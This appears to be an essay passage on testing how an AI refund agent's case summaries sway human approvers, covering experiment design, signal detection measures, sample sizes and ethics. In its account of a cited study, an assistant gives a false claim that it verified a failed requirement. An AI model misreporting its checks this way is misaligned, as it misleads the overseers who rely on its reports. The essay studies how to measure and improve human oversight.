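The main objection to neutral summaries is that customers often mix facts with feelings, so removing the feelings can remove facts too. If the headphones customer writes in a panic that the left earpiece got so hot it burned them, a model told to keep the tone calm might write only "the customer reports a fault". The approver would then miss a safety problem that could affect other buyers, whether or not the refund is approved.

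Personal details can also change what the evidence shows. If the customer is deaf and a neighbour made the day-5 call for them, that explains why a search under the customer's number found no record of it. A summariser might leave out the disability as background, and the approver would then take the empty log as stronger evidence than it is. Hardship matters less in this dispute, because under the policy it doesn't affect the $240 refund. But the approver can choose any goodwill credit up to $50, and can reasonably consider how badly the fault affected the customer. Even the customer's distress may be relevant there, since a goodwill credit is partly meant to make up for it.

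Neutral summaries would mainly harm customers whose case depends on their circumstances. Someone whose order date settles the matter would lose nothing. A summary may also include a disability that a customer describes in formal language but omit one mentioned in the middle of an angry message. That would add to the advantage that well-written complaints already seem to have.

One response is to keep the main summary neutral and put such facts in a separate field. In this invented example, the agent copies the customer's exact words there, and the company's rules determine what each circumstance can affect.

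| Circumstance | Customer's words | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | "The left side got so hot it burned my ear." | A report to the product safety team, whatever the approver decides about the refund |
| Disability | "I'm deaf, so my neighbour phoned for me." | A search for calls from the neighbour's number |
| Hardship | "My child has been ill for weeks." | The size of a goodwill credit, but not the $240 refund |

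The threat to post a bad review gets no row because the policy gives it no role in any decision. The last column is meant to stop sympathy for the sick child from influencing the decision about the phone call. It may not fully work, because an approver can't easily forget what they have just read. As with earlier refunds, the company could show the hardship row only once the approver is choosing a credit.

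The experiment on emergency calls is the closest test of this idea. Descriptive flags from a biased AI didn't bias people's decisions, which suggests that flags are less likely to mislead people than recommendations are. But if people largely ignored the flags, they might also ignore a true statement that a customer is deaf. The experiment had no field for hardship, disability or safety, so we can't tell from it whether such a field would lead to fairer decisions.

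The field also creates new risks. Customers who learn what it records may invent an illness. The agent also decides which customer statements to include, and an empty field could mean that nothing relevant happened or that the agent never asked. More staff would see private medical details, so the company might show an approver only the consequence, such as "search for calls from another number".

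Cases that never reach an approver need attention too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends having a person approve decisions above a set value and decisions that affect vulnerable people. A company could apply this by sending a $40 request to an approver when the customer mentions a disability or an injury, even though the agent could normally settle it alone. A test of the field would need some cases where the circumstance should change the decision and others where it shouldn't. Without the second kind, a field that made approvers more generous to everyone would look like a success.

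## Measuring the effect in a working approval queue

A company's log might show that approvers accept 90% of what the agent proposes, but not whether the summaries are the reason, since most of the requests may have been justified. To find out, the company has to keep the facts of a dispute fixed, change how the customer argues or what the summary contains, and compare the decisions.

### One dispute, argued two ways

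A tester could script two versions of the headphones customer. Both say on day 41 that they reported the fault by phone on day 5, and the company's records are the same in both cases. The plain customer makes the claim once and asks for a refund. The persuasive customer also mentions the sick child, threatens a bad review and keeps arguing when the agent hesitates. The agent talks with each customer and writes a summary. Different approvers, chosen at random, then judge the two summaries, because someone who saw both would recognise the case.

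effect of persuasion = approval rate after the persuasive conversation − approval rate after the plain one

If 80% of approvers grant the $240 after the persuasive conversation and 70% after the plain one, the effect is 10 percentage points. All of these approvals are unjustified. The tester also needs disputes where policy does support the refund, for example because the call is on record. Persuasion might raise approvals in those disputes too, which would help customers who are owed money.

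Some approvers can open the conversation, so the customer may also influence them directly. To separate this influence from that of the agent's summary, the tester repeats the experiment with a summary that software builds only from company records. That summary is the same for both customers, so any remaining difference must come from reading the conversation or from chance. If the effect falls from 10 points to 3, the agent's summary accounted for about 7 points. The split is approximate because approvers may read more of the conversation when the summary contains less information. If approvers see only the summary, the repeat is unnecessary because the customer cannot influence them directly.

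The tester should run each conversation several times to get more than one pair of summaries, because in *DRIP-R* the same model often reached different outcomes when it handled a scenario twice. They also need dozens of different disputes, since 300 decisions about the headphones would mostly show the effect in that one dispute.

Persuasive customers also tend to write more, and a longer conversation may lead to a longer summary. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists length among the features that can distort estimates of the effect of a text's content. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) found that such features can badly bias simple comparisons between texts. To control for length, the tester could add neutral questions to the plain conversation, such as how long a refund takes to arrive.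 This matters if the company wants to know why persuasion works. If it only wants to know whether persistent customers get more money, it doesn't need to match the lengths, because writing more is part of being persistent.

### Changing one part of the summary at a time

The paired test can't show which part of the summary changed the decision. A factorial experiment can, because it uses every combination of the features under study. For the headphones, the tester would write the summaries and vary three things:

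- **Wording:** the phone call appears as a fact or as the customer's claim.
- **History:** the summary mentions or omits the two goodwill refunds.
- **Recommendation:** the summary recommends a full refund or recommends nothing.

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. The missing call record could be a fourth feature, which would make 16.

Every decision counts towards all the comparisons. With 800 decisions spread evenly over eight versions, approvers make 400 with a recommendation in the summary and 400 without, and the same 800 can be used to measure the effects of wording and history. The experiment can also show whether one feature's effect depends on another. For example, stating the call as fact might have a large effect only when the summary doesn't mention the empty call log. Measuring a difference like that takes about four times as many decisions as measuring a single feature's effect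 of the same size. The same applies to comparing the effect of persuasion under the agent's summary with its effect under the record-only one.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran an experiment of this type with five language models as approvers. The models judged 19 tasks in which an assistant recommended a restaurant that either met all the user's requirements or failed one. The recommendation and the customer reviews stayed fixed. The researchers varied the assistant's account of how it had checked its work, from no account to a detailed one that could include a false claim that it had verified the failed requirement. They also varied whether each review was labelled with the restaurant it described.

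The models caught at least 99% of errors however elaborate the accounts were, but more elaborate accounts led some models to reject more correct recommendations. In the worst case, wrong rejections rose from 58% to 96%. Labelling the reviews reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

People may react differently, but the experiment is a useful guide to test design. If the test had included only incorrect recommendations, the extra rejections would have looked like vigilance. The review that exposed each error was always on the screen, which is probably why detection was nearly perfect. A test of case summaries needs some versions that leave out the decisive record in order to measure the harm from the omission.

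### Leniency and discernment

If a new summary leads to more unjustified approvals, approvers may have become more generous to everyone or worse at telling good requests from bad ones. A reminder to be strict could help with the first problem, but not with the second if approvers are missing evidence such as a call record.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study perception, separates the two. It assumes that an approver forms an impression of how strong each request is and approves those above a personal threshold. Justified requests look stronger on average, but the two groups overlap. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas, which for approvals become:

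d′ = z(justified approval rate) − z(unjustified approval rate)

c = −½ × [z(justified approval rate) + z(unjustified approval rate)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(20%) is −0.84. The sensitivity, d′, is 0 for an approver who can't tell the two kinds of request apart, and rises as they get better at it. The criterion, c, is negative if the approver leans towards approving and positive if they lean towards refusing.

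In this invented example, 80 of 100 requests are justified. The "warm" summary describes every customer sympathetically. The "vague" summary leaves out the call records, whichever side they would have helped.

| Summary | Justified approval rate | Unjustified approval rate | d′ | c | Requests approved | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 68 | 80 |
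| Warm | 90% | 34% | 1.69 | −0.43 | 79 | 85 |
| Vague | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 62 | 70 |

The warm summary makes approvers more lenient but barely changes their ability to tell justified requests from unjustified ones. They make more correct decisions only because most requests are justified. The vague summary weakens that ability without making approvers more lenient. A company that tracked only total approvals would think its staff had become stricter, even though the unjustified approval rate had risen by half.

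Leniency isn't necessarily a fault. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives a formula for the best threshold when someone checks AI-assisted work. Adapted to refunds, it means approving a request when

strength of the evidence > (unjustified requests ÷ justified requests) × (cost of a wrong approval ÷ cost of a wrong refusal)

As with an agent's "approve", the strength of evidence is how many times more likely it is for a justified request than for an unjustified one. If 80 of 100 requests are justified and both kinds of error cost the same, the best threshold for approval is a strength of 0.25. For approvers with a d′ of 1.68, that corresponds to a c of about −0.82, so they are too strict even with the warm summary. A c of 0 would be right if a wrong approval cost four times as much as a wrong refusal. The company has to decide what each error costs before it can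 judge whether a shift in leniency is good or bad, but a fall in d′ is bad whatever the costs.

Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, used these measures in an experiment with 290 people. Participants judged whether sets of 16 words contained a theme, with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Three designs that included a recommendation lowered c by 0.19 to 0.34 compared with no AI. A design that let people explore the evidence without a recommendation caused no detectable change. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed detectably between the groups, so a count of correct answers would have missed the effect. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge made no difference to c.

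Word puzzles are very different from refunds, but the result suggests what to look for when an agent adds "approve" to its summaries. In two of the three designs with a recommendation, people also lowered their threshold between the practice rounds and the test rounds. A one-afternoon test could therefore underestimate the effect on someone who works with recommendations every day.

Both measures can change at once. The published rates from the four-screen experiment by Hossain and colleagues imply that d′ was higher with the consequence screen than with the short description (1.77 versus 1.26), as was c (−0.19 versus −0.75). People who saw the consequence screen were therefore more discerning and less lenient.

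The formulas have some practical limits:

- They need a yes or a no. If an approver can give $50 or ask for a phone bill, the tester has to decide in advance what counts as approval, and should report overpayments and requests for proof separately.
- They fail at 0% and 100%, where z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of approvals and 1 to the number of requests, so no approvals in ten unjustified requests becomes 0.5 ÷ 11, or 4.5%.
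- They assume that approvers' impressions follow bell curves of equal width for justified and unjustified requests. Stanislaw and Todorov point out that yes-or-no answers can't test this, but ratings can. Approvers could rate each request from 1 (certainly unjustified) to 6 (certainly justified) before deciding.

### How many decisions a test needs

Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give a formula for comparing two percentages, p₁ and p₂:

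decisions per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

An arm is a group of decisions made with the same version of the summary. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, or chance of detecting a difference of the stated size, at 80%. To detect a fall in the approval rate from 80% to 70%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.37 ÷ 0.01, or about 290 decisions per arm. Detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 1,090 per arm, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

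The formula assumes that the decisions are independent. If the company assigns whole approvers to one version or the other, they aren't, because a generous approver is generous in case after case. The intraclass correlation measures how alike one person's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than those of different people) to 1 (identical). The required number then grows by a factor called the design effect:

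design effect = 1 + (cases per approver − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 50 cases each and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45, so the test needs about 1,000 decisions per arm instead of 290. The table gives the numbers for other set-ups, all assuming a fall from 80% to 70%.

| Cases per approver | Intraclass correlation | Decisions per arm | Approvers per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
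| 50 | 0.01 | 430 | 9 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 1,710 | 34 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 420 | 42 |

Naqvi and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.10 as the typical range for teaching programmes and clinical sites. Nobody seems to have published a figure for refund approvers, so a company would have to estimate one from its own log.

A small company can't make up for having few approvers by running the test for longer. With a correlation of 0.05, each approver contributes at most as much information as 20 independent decisions, however many cases they judge. Five approvers per arm therefore provide at most as much information as 100 independent decisions, and reaching 290 takes at least 15 approvers per arm. Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, also recommend a statistical correction for trials with fewer than about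 40 groups, which here means 40 approvers in total.

They advise researchers to randomise at the lowest possible level. In an approval queue, that means assigning each request to a version at random, so that every approver works with both. One person's generosity then affects both arms equally, and roughly 290 decisions per arm may be enough. The drawback is contamination, because an approver who sees "no call found" on some screens may start to wonder about the call log when reading Summary A. This would normally make the measured difference smaller than the real one. Having everyone switch versions halfway through doesn't solve the problem, because people can't forget what they learned from the better screen.

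The number of unjustified requests is often the tighter limit. Detecting a rise in the unjustified approval rate from 20% to 30% also takes about 290 decisions per arm, but all of them must be on unjustified requests. If one request in ten is unjustified, the company needs 2,900 requests per arm. If it used prepared cases, it could make half of them unjustified and need only 580 per arm, though approvers who noticed so many bad requests might become stricter than usual.

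This is a lot of work for a company that just wants to know whether its approval step works. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the same dilemma for the European Union's AI Act in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* Checklists are simple but may be ineffective, while experiments take a lot of resources. For refunds, a checklist could confirm that an approver clicked a button, but not whether a better summary would have changed their decision.

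### Establishing the right answer

To calculate the two approval rates, somebody has to decide which requests were justified. Two reviewers could judge each case separately after reading the full conversation, the records and the policy, without seeing the summary, the recommendation or the approver's decision. A third person would settle disagreements. Cases where the policy is unclear enough that both answers are defensible should go in a separate category, because labeling them "justified" or "unjustified" would count some reasonable approval decisions as mistakes.

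The customer's arguments can also sway reviewers who read the full conversation, so each reviewer in the paired test should read only one version of a dispute. If reviewers judge the persuasive versions more favourably, either the arguments swayed them or the script accidentally changed a relevant fact. The tester can check the scripts for such changes and then set one correct answer for both versions.

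Another difficulty with real cases is that the decision can affect what anyone later learns. If the approver pays the $240 immediately, nobody asks the customer for a phone bill, and if the approver refuses, the customer may give up without sending one. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A company can reduce it by picking a random sample of approved and refused requests and looking equally hard for new evidence in both. Reviewers should then record both whether the decision was right on the evidence the company held at the time and whether the customer turned out to be owed the money. Refusing the refund without a phone bill could have been right on that evidence even if the customer was owed the money.

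*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with the same problem at a court in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge decided whether to release arrested people on a signature or require cash bail, and saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random subset of hearings. When the judge required bail, nobody could observe how the person would have behaved if released without it. The researchers showed that random assignment still lets them estimate the difference in error rates with and without the recommendation, even though neither rate can be calculated on its own.

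In interim data from about 1,900 hearings, the judge agreed with the recommendation 75.5% of the time when the judge could see it and 69.9% when the judge couldn't. The judge's error rate didn't change detectably. The trial shows that researchers can randomise a recommendation case by case while a person makes real decisions. The method works only if the people affected don't know whether the judge saw the recommendation, so a refund test would also have to keep customers from learning which summary the approver read.

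### Testing on real customers

A company shouldn't show an approver a deliberately false summary when a real customer's money depends on the decision. The factorial experiment includes such summaries, so it should use only prepared cases or closed disputes whose outcomes are final. If the tester puts prepared cases into the normal queue, software has to block payments on them, and approvers should know beforehand that the queue will sometimes contain tests.

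For open disputes, a company can start by having a second approver judge the same request with the new summary, while only the first approver's decision counts. If the new version does no obvious harm, the company can randomly assign the old and new versions to live requests, provided it would be willing to use either for everyone. Reviewers should check a sample every week, and the company should end the test if the new version blocks more than a preset number of justified refunds. Customers who were wrongly denied a refund because of the test should get one. Those who received too much should keep it, because asking for it back would make them pay for the company's experiment.

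Approvers are also subjects of the test, and it can reveal who makes the most mistakes. The company should therefore promise not to use the results to discipline anyone. Otherwise, approvers may check cases far more carefully than usual during the test. Hemming and Taljaard warn against randomising whole groups in the belief that this avoids the need for individual consent. They also consider it unethical to expose people to a study whose design is too biased to answer its question. The same objection applies to a test that is too small to do so, such as one with five approvers per arm.

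Companies already run large randomised tests on refunds. *When AI Decides*, by Fang, Wu and colleagues, reports a field experiment run with a global e-commerce platform on nearly one million customers. The treatment group received AI-generated offers of a partial refund that let them keep the product, while the control group had to return the product for a full refund. The AI offers increased total refund payments, but they also reduced processing costs and raised the long-term value of customers, so the platform's profits rose. Customers who received the offers bought more afterwards, though some showed signs of strategic behaviour.

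The experiment had no human approvers, so its results can't show how summaries affect them. The results also don't isolate the effect of the AI's judgement, because the two groups differed in the size of the refund and whether customers had to return anything. But they are a reason to keep tracking customers after the decision. A summary that increases refunds may cost the company less than it seems if customers stay, but more if customers learn which arguments get refunds.

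A million customers are also much easier to find than 40 approvers. Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* describes a 17-day experiment at Taobao, a Chinese online marketplace, that randomised 647 customer service workers rather than customers. The 345 workers in the control group handled every chat themselves. In the other group, an AI system handled some chats while workers watched and took over when a chat seemed likely to fail. These workers could see the chats, so the experiment didn't test approval from a summary, but it had 16 times as many staff as the 40 approvers needed in the example with 50 cases each.
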